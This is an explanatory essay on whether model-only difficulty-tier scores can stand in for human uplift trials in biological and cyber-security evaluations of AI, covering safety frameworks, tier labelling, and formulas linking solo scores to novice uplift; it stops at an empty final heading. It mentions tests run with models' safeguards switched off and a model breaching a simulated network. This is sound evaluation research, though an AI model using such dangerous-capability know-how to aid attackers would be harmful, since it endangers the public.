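# Can task difficulty tiers stand in for human participant uplift trials?

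## What an uplift trial measures and why a cheaper test is wanted

An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with help from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Researchers have run such trials in education and the workplace, but the ones that matter for AI safety concern biology and cyber security, where an AI might let people with little training do damage that used to require a specialist. These trials are slow, so developers and outside testers rely on a quicker method. They give the tasks to the AI alone, note how skilled a human would have to be to do them, and infer from the AI's score how much it would help someone less skilled. Companies decide partly on such scores which models to release and with what safeguards, so a faulty inference could lead them to the wrong decision.

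In the autumn of 2026, SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk before their release, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about research and laboratory work. Specialists had scored 21.6%. The model's score doesn't show whether a novice, a person with little or no training in the field, could use the model to do what the specialists do, because the test involved no novices and no laboratory work.

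### Comparing people with people

Uplift is the change in a person's performance caused by access to an AI. Researchers can't observe it directly in one person, because someone who has done the task once, with or without the AI, no longer comes to it fresh. They therefore compare groups. They recruit a pool of people, randomly assign some of them to use the AI, and give everyone the same task and the same amount of time.

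Random assignment matters because people who choose to use an AI differ from people who do not. They may be more motivated or better with computers, and might have done better anyway. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives differences in motivation as one reason why success among AI users does not show that the AI caused it. A trial that assigns participants at random is usually called a *randomized controlled trial*. With enough participants, random assignment spreads such differences about evenly across both groups, so if the gap in results is larger than chance would explain, the AI is the likely cause.

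Participants in the control arm work without the AI but usually have internet access. *Long-Form Tasks*, which Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink wrote for the British government body now called the AI Security Institute, describes this internet-only comparison as the "gold standard" for measuring how helpful a model is. Much of what an AI can tell a novice is already on the web, and a novice with bad intentions would have the web anyway. If the control arm had no internet access, the measured benefit of the AI would include any help that a search engine could have supplied.

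A trial can still go wrong after random assignment. If control participants secretly use a chatbot, the two groups become more alike, and an AI that helps will look less useful than it is. A developer may also update the model partway through the study. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers monitor what participants use and keep the model version the same throughout.

Some studies add an expert baseline, the score of trained specialists on the same tasks without AI. It shows roughly how hard the tasks are and what a professional standard would look like, whereas a control arm of novices is meant to isolate the AI's effect on novices. Specialists who hurry, or who answer outside their own subfield, produce a low baseline that is easier for an AI to beat. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting biological and chemical tests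 of AI, therefore asks developers to state whom they recruited as a human baseline, how they elicited those people's best performance, and where the human test differed from the AI's.

### Risk ratios and odds ratios

Suppose 5 of 100 novices in the control arm complete a task, and 17 of 100 novices with the AI do. The difference is 12 percentage points. Researchers often report one of two common ratios instead.

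The risk ratio divides the success rate with the AI by the rate without it, which gives 0.17 / 0.05 = 3.4. The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often something bad. The odds ratio instead compares the odds, or successes per failure. The odds are 17 to 83 (about 0.205) with the AI and 5 to 95 (about 0.053) without it, so the odds ratio is about 3.9.

The risk ratio and the odds ratio are close when success is rare and diverge as it becomes common. A rise from 50% to 80% has a risk ratio of only 1.6 but an odds ratio of 4, which does not mean that four times as many people succeed. Anyone judging a danger also needs the underlying rates, because neither ratio shows the starting point. A rise from 0.5% to 1.7% has the same risk ratio, 3.4, as the rise from 5% to 17%, but it means 12 more successes per thousand people instead of 120.

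### Testing the model alone

In a model-only test, the AI works through a set of tasks without a human user, and testers score what it produces. In the version considered here, testers sort the tasks into difficulty tiers by the skill or experience a human would need, from novice to expert. They then report a tier score, which is the share of tasks in a tier that the AI completes alone. People infer that if a model alone can complete tasks that normally take an expert, a novice who has the model can now do what used to take an expert. They are using the tier score as a proxy for the uplift that a trial with human participants would measure.

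A substitute for uplift trials is appealing largely because evaluators have little time before a model's release. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted a final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. A trial of the kind that Pencharz and colleagues describe can give participants weeks for a single task, and they must be recruited first. Pencharz and colleagues conclude that evaluators cannot reasonably run such labour-intensive studies on every new model.

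They responded by building a better proxy. Short quiz questions, they argue, test what a model knows but not whether it could guide a person through a long experiment. So they asked models for a complete step-by-step plan for a harmless project, such as making a petunia resistant to a pesticide. A second AI graded each plan from 0 to 10 against an expert-written rubric, where a score below 5 meant that the plan lacked something essential. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, passed in 86% of its attempts. Human experts then regraded a small sample of the passing plans and marked down more than 70% of them, often because a plan did not name a particular component that the rubric required.

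Better rubrics can reduce the grading problem, but Pencharz and colleagues also report a more fundamental limit. They believe their test is a helpful proxy for uplift trials in which participants submit text, such as code or a written plan, but they say it is unclear whether this holds for laboratory trials. Written answers involve no trial and error, while working out why an experiment failed is likely to be a major obstacle in a laboratory. Their claim is narrower than the usual inference from tier scores, and they had both run uplift trials and designed a substitute for them.

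### What the safety frameworks ask

In biology, developers mostly define danger by how much an AI helps people. If they defined it by what an AI can do unaided, replacing human uplift trials with task difficulty tiers would hardly matter.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 2026) has a threshold for models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", and gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) refers to uplift for "low to medium resourced actors".

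OpenAI's wording may change, because the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classed a model as "Critical" for cyber security, the framework's highest level.

The differences in wording affect who a trial would need to recruit. OpenAI and Anthropic describe people by training, and their novice has noticeably more training than a complete beginner. A recent chemistry graduate would qualify, for example. Google describes people by resources, so a trained biologist with little money might fit. A trial on members of the public with no science background would therefore be only loosely relevant to any of the three thresholds.

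The thresholds also don't specify a success rate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is unclear whether OpenAI's novice threshold means enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. A trial exposes this gap because it measures a success rate. If 17% of novices succeeded with the AI and 5% without it, OpenAI's wording would still leave room to argue over whether the assistance was "meaningful".

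Most of the testing under these frameworks involves no novices. OpenAI runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every model that the framework covers, and says they "measure proxies" for its thresholds. It checks the automated results with more expensive "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies. But if a model stays below preset cutoffs on the automated tests, OpenAI's internal advisory group may conclude that it is below the High threshold and recommend no further testing. So if a model were more useful to novices than its automated scores suggested, OpenAI might never run the study that would show this.

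Recent documents fit this pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published at the end of October, lists eight biological and chemical tests by name, all of them question sets or prediction tasks rather than trials with human participants. According to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra includes an exploratory exercise on how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out "on its own". Google may use automated benchmarks to confirm that a later version of a model remains below a threshold. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Helen King, a Google vice president, said in July 2026 that the company had not yet reached a critical capability level and cited the evaluations it runs throughout development.

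### Alone, with a person, and compared with what

Much of the confusion about these results comes from mixing up three quantities. The tier score measures what a model can do alone. The success rate among participants with the AI measures what people can do with it. Comparing that rate with the control arm's gives the uplift, which is how much the AI adds to what people could do without it.

These numbers need not move together, as two invented models show:

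| | Model alone | Novices with the model | Novices with the internet only | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Model B | 30% | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

Model A has twice model B's solo score but a sixth of its uplift. That could happen if model A's users failed to ask for the right thing or lacked the manual skill to follow good advice, while model B's users combined its partial answers with their own searches and kept trying until something worked. This is arithmetically possible, but evidence is needed to show whether real models and novices behave this way.

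For some thresholds, the solo score directly measures the capability in question. OpenAI's High threshold for cyber security includes "automating end-to-end cyber operations" against reasonably well-defended targets. A model that does this alone meets that description, regardless of what a novice could do with it. The problem arises when testers use a solo score to judge whether a model has reached a threshold about helping people.

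Safeguards create another gap between a model's ability and a person's. SecureBio obtained its 61% figure from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the biological filters switched off, and excluded any questions the model refused. SecureBio states that such figures do not describe the help available to ordinary users. They are useful for estimating what someone who got past the filters might obtain.

What counts as new depends on the baseline, and the frameworks use different ones. OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021, and Google compares with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's main novice threshold gives no date, though its separate threshold for novel weapons suggests the best AI models of 2023 as a reference point. An internet-only control arm in 2026 matches none of these exactly. Researchers can forbid participants to use chatbots, but they cannot restore the web as it was in 2021.

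The meaning of "uplift" depends on what is being compared. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, with no human performance involved, while researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use it for any gain that people get from access to an AI. Novices might do much better with a new model than with the internet alone, but hardly better than with the model released a few months before. A trial would need a third group of participants, using the older model, to measure both differences.

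## How tasks are sorted into novice and expert tiers

A tier score depends on how the tasks are labeled as much as on the model, and testers often label tasks without having people of different skill levels try them.

### From a threat to a score

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a tiered test for cyber security. The researchers began with records of over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical attack chains, which are sequences of tasks that must all succeed for an intrusion to work. In each chain they looked for the stages that took human attackers the most time, effort or expertise, because an AI that made those stages easier would increase the danger most. They then worked with outside organisations to write 50 new challenges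 around these bottlenecks, because a model might have seen public challenges in training.

Rodriguez and colleagues labelled the 50 challenges by difficulty. "Strawman" challenges test only whether the model can follow simple instructions. People with limited security experience should be able to solve the "easy" ones, "medium" ones take several steps, and "hard" ones can be difficult for experienced practitioners. The researchers based these labels on expert judgement and comparison with public tasks that already had difficulty ratings, not on the success rates of beginners and veterans on the challenges.

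The challenges were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a secret string hidden in a test system, so a computer can check the answer. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, since superseded, could run 30 commands per attempt. It solved both strawman challenges, 6 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. It therefore solved 12 of 50 challenges, or 24%, but only 209 of its 1,270 attempts succeeded, or 16%. The 24% figure is higher because it counts a challenge as solved even if most attempts at it failed. Comparing tier scores from two laboratories therefore requires knowing which measure each one used.

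### The AI Security Institute's four levels

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body behind the long-form tasks, has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. The glossary of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) defines four levels by the skill and experience a person would need to complete a task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) counts the tasks at each level in a selection of 70 from AISI's full suite of 96.

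| Level | The person AISI has in mind | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or no knowledge of cyber security but some technical expertise, such as a data analyst or engineer | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years of professional experience, or a less-skilled hacker for hire | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years of professional experience, or a technical expert in one specific area | 19 |
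| Expert | At least 10 years of experience and deep knowledge of several areas | 8 |

The lowest level describes a novice in security who is already comfortable with computers, so it doesn't cover the general public. The boundaries between levels are also imprecise. A list of milestones in the *Trends Report* describes apprentice level as less than one year of experience, while the glossary gives one to three years. Years of work are also a rough guide to skill at a particular task, since someone could spend a decade defending networks and rarely take a program apart to see how it works.

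For the *Trends Report*, AISI generally ran each model ten times on each task, calculated a success rate for every task, and averaged those rates. In late 2023, models succeeded on apprentice tasks less than 9% of the time. By December 2025, the best models averaged 50%. Earlier that year, AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task.

The scores then rose quickly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the Anthropic model scored 73% on expert tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it scored roughly 95% on technical non-expert tasks, 85% on apprentice tasks and 93% on practitioner tasks.

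The model did better on practitioner tasks than on apprentice tasks, but AISI had also given it a higher token limit on the practitioner tasks. Tokens are the small units of text that models read and write, so a token limit caps how long a model can keep trying. The limit was 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two lower levels and 50 million on the two upper ones. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks tested were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI warns in the same paper that a model scoring 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million.

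A model's score also depends on elicitation, the work of getting the best performance it can give. AISI staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around a leading model, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by almost 10 percentage points with no change to the model itself.

The small number of tasks is another limitation, because a model that goes from never solving one of the eight expert tasks to always solving it gains 12.5 points on its expert score.

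AISI has since built harder tests of another kind. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into AISI's most difficult simulated network in every completed run. This result can't be placed on the four-level scale because it comes from one long attack rather than a set of tasks sorted by human skill.

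### Variants, hours and human scores

Testers can also make tiers by withholding information, as AISI did in a test of plasmid design. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. Designing one on a computer means finding the right DNA sequences and joining them in the right order. In the easy variant, AISI gave the model the database keys for the sequences. In the hard variant, the model had to work out which sequences it needed and how to find them. By December 2025, models could retrieve sequences even from high-level instructions, though they still struggled to design a whole plasmid.

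This ordering needs neither human scores nor expert ratings, because the hard variant requires everything the easy one does and more. But "hard" here doesn't correspond to any particular kind of person, so a biology student might manage both variants or neither.

Completion time is easier to measure on people. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) assigns each task in AISI's cyber suite the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then used a model's results to calculate a "time horizon", the length of task the model would complete with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in the suite.

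Even the hardest tasks on that scale soon became too easy for a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, which solved all six tasks rated at eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. AISI had only a few human timings for those six tasks.

Time is a more objective label than "practitioner", but it measures how long a task takes someone who already knows how to do it, rather than how much training a person needs to do it. An expert might spot a flaw in ten minutes that a novice would not find in a month, while some tasks take experts a long time only because they are tedious.

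The most direct method is to give the same tasks to different groups of people. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was labelled this way. People with or working towards a doctorate in the relevant subject scored about 81%, and similarly qualified people from other subjects scored about 22%. A second group of experts, recruited by OpenAI, scored about 70%, so even a measured baseline depends on who takes the test.

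The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, collected these and other published human scores and tried to place people and models on one scale. On technical and scientific tests, average people ranked lowest, followed by skilled generalists, domain experts and top performers, as expected. The lab got this order only after removing 8 of its 38 tests. With all 38 included, average people ranked above domain experts.

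This happened because the groups had taken different tests. Most of the average people's scores came from common-sense questions, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI models, so the method gave them high ability ratings. When the researchers filled some of the gaps with estimated scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average people. Missing data therefore probably caused much of the reversal. Such gaps are common because few researchers pay experts to answer easy questions or ask the public to attempt doctoral ones.

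In chemistry and biology, AISI mostly uses a single measured baseline, taken from people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience. These specialists scored 38% on its open-ended biology questions, while the best models in the *Trends Report* scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%. Without scores from less trained people, these results don't show how much training the questions require.

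### Grading a plan for its usefulness

The long-form tasks, model-only tests in which a model writes a plan for somebody else to follow, have no human tiers either. Their ten-point scale rates the plan instead. To earn a given score, a plan must meet the requirements for that score and every lower one. A plan that misses one essential early requirement therefore gets a low mark however good the rest is, just as one missing step can ruin an experiment. Pencharz and colleagues had the AI grader mark each plan ten times and took the median. They also recorded a separate score that gives flawed plans partial credit for what they get right.

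Some runs simulated a user by sending the model standard follow-up questions asking it to improve its plan, or by having a second copy of the model criticise the draft. Neither substitutes for a real novice, who may not notice that a step is missing or know what to ask about it.

The human experts regraded only plans that the AI grader had passed, so they could not catch good plans that it had wrongly failed. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that the grader can fail a plan that uses a valid method the rubric does not list. They also had no expert baseline, so they could not tell whether a score of 7 was better or worse than a specialist's.

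AISI later checked plans in a wet lab, a laboratory for physical work with biological or chemical materials. According to the *Trends Report*, models began to produce feasible plans in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in the lab that selected plans could work. This is better evidence than agreement between graders, but it doesn't show whether a novice could carry out the plans. AISI has examined that separately in studies with human participants.

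### Hard for people and hard for models

Any ladder from novice to expert assumes that tasks which are harder for people are, broadly, harder for models too. Some evidence supports this. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimated how difficult tasks are for models from the pattern of which models solved which tasks. They used a formula from educational testing:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

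P is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. Liu and colleagues compared b with human completion times for 170 tasks collected by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They found that b was strongly correlated with the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit. Each one-unit increase in b corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

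The match was weaker on Cybench, a set of challenges from cyber security competitions, where R² was 0.45, and that figure excludes tasks that no model solved. The METR tasks range from single computer operations to research projects. Nearly any solver will find a research project harder than a single operation, so agreement across that range is weaker evidence about neighbouring tiers, such as apprentice and practitioner.

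*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar formula to the results of thousands of models. On most of its question sets, human labels such as school grade and expert ratings had only a weak relation to difficulty for models, or none. The number of reasoning steps correlated with that difficulty at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. Some of the labels are crude, such as the length of the answer, and none is a measured human success rate. The study is therefore stronger evidence against convenient labels than against carefully measured ones.

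A puzzle experiment suggests how both results can be right. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) gave the same 100 puzzles, of five types, to people and to three recent models. They measured difficulty by how long people took and how much reasoning text the models produced. Within a type, puzzles that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles were the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

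The same thing could happen within a cyber suite, because AISI's tiers mix several skills, including cryptography and attacks on websites. In an invented example, a model solves 90% of cryptography tasks and 30% of web tasks at every level. If the apprentice tier has 5 cryptography tasks and 20 web tasks, the model scores 42% on it. If the expert tier has 6 cryptography tasks and 2 web tasks, the model scores 75%. The model looks better at expert work only because the expert tier has a larger share of cryptography tasks. Separate scores for each skill within a tier would show whether something like this was happening.

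The mismatch between human and AI difficulty can also be larger for short tasks than for long ones. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of office-style computer work, sorted tasks by estimated human time. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for AI agents. Of those that would take under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents, and 44.4% were hard. A person who can do the long tasks can usually do the short ones, but we can't assume this of these agents.

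Choosing tasks because people fail at them can also make a model look better than people when it performs close to chance. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) tested people and a video model on questions about how objects move. On the questions that fewer than half of the people got right, people averaged 30.7% and the model averaged 50.4%, close to what guessing would achieve. The model scored higher because this comparison used only questions on which people did worse than chance.

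Agreement between human and model difficulty also varies by model. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested small models on computer code deliberately made hard to read. Models trained to reason step by step shared some of the human pattern of difficulty, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, while other models shared almost none of it.

The tiers are still useful as a rough gauge of progress across many tasks. DeepMind's model did worse at each higher level, and the models AISI tested could do some apprentice tasks well before any could do an expert one. The tiers are much less reliable for predicting whether a particular model can do a particular task, and a model that scores high on the expert tier may still fail some tasks in the lower tiers.

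### What "50% on the apprentice tier" means

AISI's figure from December 2025 means that the best models succeeded, on average, in half of their attempts at tasks that AISI judged to need one to three years of experience. A model could reach this average by always solving half the tasks and never solving the rest, or by solving every task in about half of its attempts. The second kind of model would be much more useful to someone who can check the result and try again. With five independent attempts, it would solve any given task at least once about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), while the first kind would still fail half the tasks.

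The figure doesn't include the success rate of real apprentices on the same tasks under similar limits, so it doesn't show that the models were half as good as an apprentice or that they matched the weaker half of apprentices. People with two years' experience might solve 90% of the tasks or 40%. The tasks also test single skills in self-contained systems, which is only part of what someone in a junior security job does.

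AISI's staff also supplied the tools and ran the models, so the 50% figure is not a success rate for people using the same models.

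## What must hold before a tier score can predict help to a novice

Suppose a model working alone completes 80% of the tasks in an expert tier. Anyone who concludes that a novice with this model can now do most of what an expert does is relying on five assumptions:

- Novices fail these tasks without the AI.
- Novices can get the same help out of the model that the testers got.
- Novices can carry out what the model advises.
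- Success on single tasks adds up to success at the whole job.
- The model's bad advice does little harm.

A model-only test gives no direct evidence for any of these, because no novice takes part in it.

### A formula for the inference

A simple formula shows how much each assumption matters. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Let p0 be a novice's chance of success without the AI, and let s be the tier score. Let e be the share of the model's ability that the novice manages to elicit, and x the share of that help that the novice manages to execute. The chance that the AI's help gets the novice through the task is then

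h = s · e · x

If the help fails, the novice falls back on other resources and still succeeds with probability p0. This gives

success with the AI = h + (1 − h) · p0

uplift = h · (1 − p0)

With s = 0.8, e = 0.5, x = 0.5 and p0 = 0.05, h is 0.2. The novice succeeds 24% of the time with the AI, so the uplift is 0.19. Treating the tier score as the novice's success rate with the AI would give an uplift of s − p0 = 0.75, almost four times as much.

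| Tier score (s) | Elicited (e) | Executed (x) | Success without AI (p0) | Naive reading (s − p0) | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

The naive reading is about right only in the first row, where the novice elicits and executes everything. The model in the fourth row has half the tier score of the model in the second row but produces more uplift, because people can use nearly all of what it offers.

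The last two rows matter for recent models, whose scores on some tiers are already close to the maximum. A better interface raises e from 0.5 to 0.8, which increases uplift by more than half without changing the tier score. Once a model has nearly solved a tier, most further increases in uplift have to come from e and x, which the tier score doesn't measure.

### Whether novices fail without the AI

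Only a control arm can measure p0. A tier label is someone's judgement of who should be able to do a task, and that judgement can be wrong.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make common laboratory bacteria produce a particular protein. All of them had the internet, and half also had ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that the task had "low resolving power" because the volunteers without ChatGPT mostly coped. If most of the control group can finish a task, an AI has little room to improve the results. However, specialists helped volunteers who got stuck, so the novices may have looked more capable than they were.

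The value of p0 also depends on what the control participants are allowed to use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many capability thresholds do not specify whether the human baseline includes help from an AI. If the control participants have an older model, the extra uplift from a new one is (h2 − h1) · (1 − p0), where h1 is for the older model and h2 is for the new one. A new model with h2 = 0.20 adds 19 percentage points over the internet alone, but less than 5 over an older model with h1 = 0.15.

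### Getting the help and using it

A medical trial by Bean and colleagues shows that people using a model can do much worse than the model does alone. The models identified the right condition 95% of the time when given a single, complete question written by doctors. People who used the models in conversation identified it 34% of the time, which was no better than people without them.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) divided this fall into stages in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*. Accuracy dropped to 83% when the questions came from patients, and to 64% when the single question became a conversation. The remaining 30 points were lost between the models' replies and the users' final answers. In the formula, e is about 0.67 (0.64 / 0.95) and x is about 0.53 (0.34 / 0.64). These figures are rough because some users would have found the right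 answer without help.

Raman and colleagues argue that better model-only tests could close the first 31 points of the gap, for instance by using real users' questions and longer conversations. Model-only tests can't close the last 30 points, because those depend on what people do with the answer. A developer can therefore improve its estimate of e without running a full trial, but measuring x requires human participants.

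Chang, Anderson and Hofman found a similar division in *ChatBench* (2025). They gave school and university questions to two models alone, to people alone, and to people using the models. They then looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user got the question wrong even though GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, always answered it correctly alone. In 64% of these conversations, the model never gave the user the right answer, often because the user had asked a slightly different question or left out a necessary fact. In the other 36%, the model gave the right answer but the user submitted a different one.

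Across all the questions, the model's solo accuracy correlated only weakly with how much it improved people's answers (0.26 or 0.27, depending on whether they had tried the question first). Solo accuracy also overstated the difference between models. GPT-4o beat a much smaller model by 25 percentage points when both worked alone, but people using GPT-4o beat people using the smaller model by only 5 to 9 points.

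The way testers question the model also affects how closely its solo scores match users' scores. When Chang and colleagues required the models to reply with a single letter, as many benchmarks do, the two differed by 21 points on average. When the models could answer freely, as they do in a chat, the difference fell to 10 points.

If e and x stayed constant as models improved, a higher tier score would at least mean proportionally more uplift. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested this with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who worked alone or with one of 13 models. On writing and analysis tasks, graders scored the models' own work about half a point higher, on a seven-point scale, for every tenfold increase in training compute. The best models scored as high as 6 on their own, but people using the models averaged about 4.35 whichever model they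 had, so users of the strongest models turned in worse work than those models produced alone. People without AI averaged 3.52. In the formula's terms, s rose, but the product of e and x fell enough to cancel the increase.

This doesn't happen everywhere. Merali's earlier *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) reports an experiment with 300 professional translators, whose speed and quality improved as the models grew. The gains were four times larger for the less skilled translators. Together, the two experiments show that the relation between solo scores and assisted performance can vary from one kind of work to another. Both involved professionals working in their own field, so neither shows what e and x would be for a novice in biology.

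These people also used ordinary chat tools. An AI agent can now carry out many computer tasks, and its user may only need to ask for the right thing. In that case x is close to 1, and the tier score predicts uplift better. In a laboratory, the user still has to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a laboratory trial published in 2026, suggests that skills such as keeping samples free of contamination may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. The same tier score could therefore mean much more uplift in cyber security than in laboratory work.

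### From single tasks to a whole job

A tier score is an average over separate tasks, while a real project requires many steps to succeed in order. If a job has five independent steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

The three-day Los Alamos pilot shows this on a small scale. On the first attempt, four of the five control participants passed day one, but only one passed day two and went on to finish day three. All five participants with ChatGPT passed day one, and three passed day two and finished day three. The gap between the groups grew from one person after day one to two after day two, but with so few people, chance could easily have produced the difference.

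When an AI helps on every step, multiplying the steps' success rates gives a larger risk ratio for the whole job than for any single step. The difference in success rates may shrink or grow, depending on how reliable each step is. Suppose an AI raises a novice's success rate from 50% to 70% on each of five steps. The success rate for the whole job then rises from about 3% to 17%. That is a gain of 14 points instead of 20, but it makes the novice more than five times as likely to finish.

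Real steps are seldom independent, and the dependence can raise or lower the overall success rate. A novice who can see that a step has failed may be able to repeat it. One retry turns an 80% step into a 96% step, and five of those in a row succeed about 82% of the time. If the failure isn't visible until the end, the novice won't know which step to repeat. If the model scores 80% because it always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, a job that includes one unsolved task will fail every time, unless the novice can do that task without help.

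The average can also hide a large gain. A novice who succeeds 90% of the time at each of four steps, but only 5% of the time at the fifth, finishes the job about 3% of the time. An AI that is useless on the four easy steps but raises success on the hard one to 50% brings that to about 33%. Its average score over all five steps could still be low. To find this kind of help, testers have to know which step stops novices and test it separately.

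### When advice does harm

AI advice can lead people away from a method that would have worked, but in the basic formula, the worst an AI can do is fail to help. While preparing the Los Alamos study, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound. It frequently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The model they chose for the study seemed not to have this problem, but users complained that sorting through its long replies slowed them down.

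Let d be the share of a novice's own chance of success that bad advice destroys. In the AI arm, p0 then becomes (1 − d) · p0, and

uplift = h · (1 − p0) − (1 − h) · d · p0

If 60% of novices can do a task without AI, and h = 0.1 and d = 0.5, their success rate with the AI is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.37, so uplift is −23 points. In the expert-tier example above, where p0 is 0.05, the same d reduces uplift only from 19 points to 17, because most novices would have failed anyway. Bad advice therefore matters more on the routine steps of a long job, where novices would usually have succeeded without AI.

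*ChatBench* provides an estimate, because some participants answered each question first alone and then with the AI. With the AI, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. In the formula, the first figure is h and the second is (1 − h) · d, so d is about 0.22. If those rates applied to everyone, the AI would reduce accuracy only among people who got more than about 84% of the answers right on their own. However, the questions were multiple-choice, so some of the corrections may have been lucky guesses.

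The medical trial is harder to explain. The models often gave correct advice, yet people with access to them did no better than people without it. Bad advice could have cancelled the benefit, or the correct advice could have gone mainly to people who would have reached the right answer anyway. The formula leaves out the second possibility because it treats help as equally likely to reach those who would have failed and those who would have succeeded.

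### When the score is too low

Apart from the hidden-step example, everything so far makes a tier score overstate uplift, but a tier score can also understate it. A tester may send one prompt and grade the reply, while a user can ask follow-up questions, point out a mistake or paste in an error message. If the user gets more out of the model this way than the tester did, e is greater than 1.

*ChatBench* includes some questions that models answered correctly less than 10% of the time when working alone, but that people using the models still got right. In nearly half of those conversations, the model supplied the right answer after the user rephrased the question. Users also sometimes recognised a wrong answer and corrected it themselves. People using GPT-4o did better than the model alone on 15% of questions, and people using the smaller model did better than that model alone on 44%.

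In Merali's experiment with consultants and other professionals, the weaker models alone scored between 3.3 and 3.7, about the same as people without AI. People using those models scored about 4.3, higher than either alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI often scored below the models alone. The main exception was one set of hard short-answer questions.

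A pass mark can also hide partial help. A plan with one serious gap fails the test, but a persistent novice might fill the gap from another source. Testers who record only passes and failures would score that plan the same as a useless one.

### What medicine learned from surrogate endpoints

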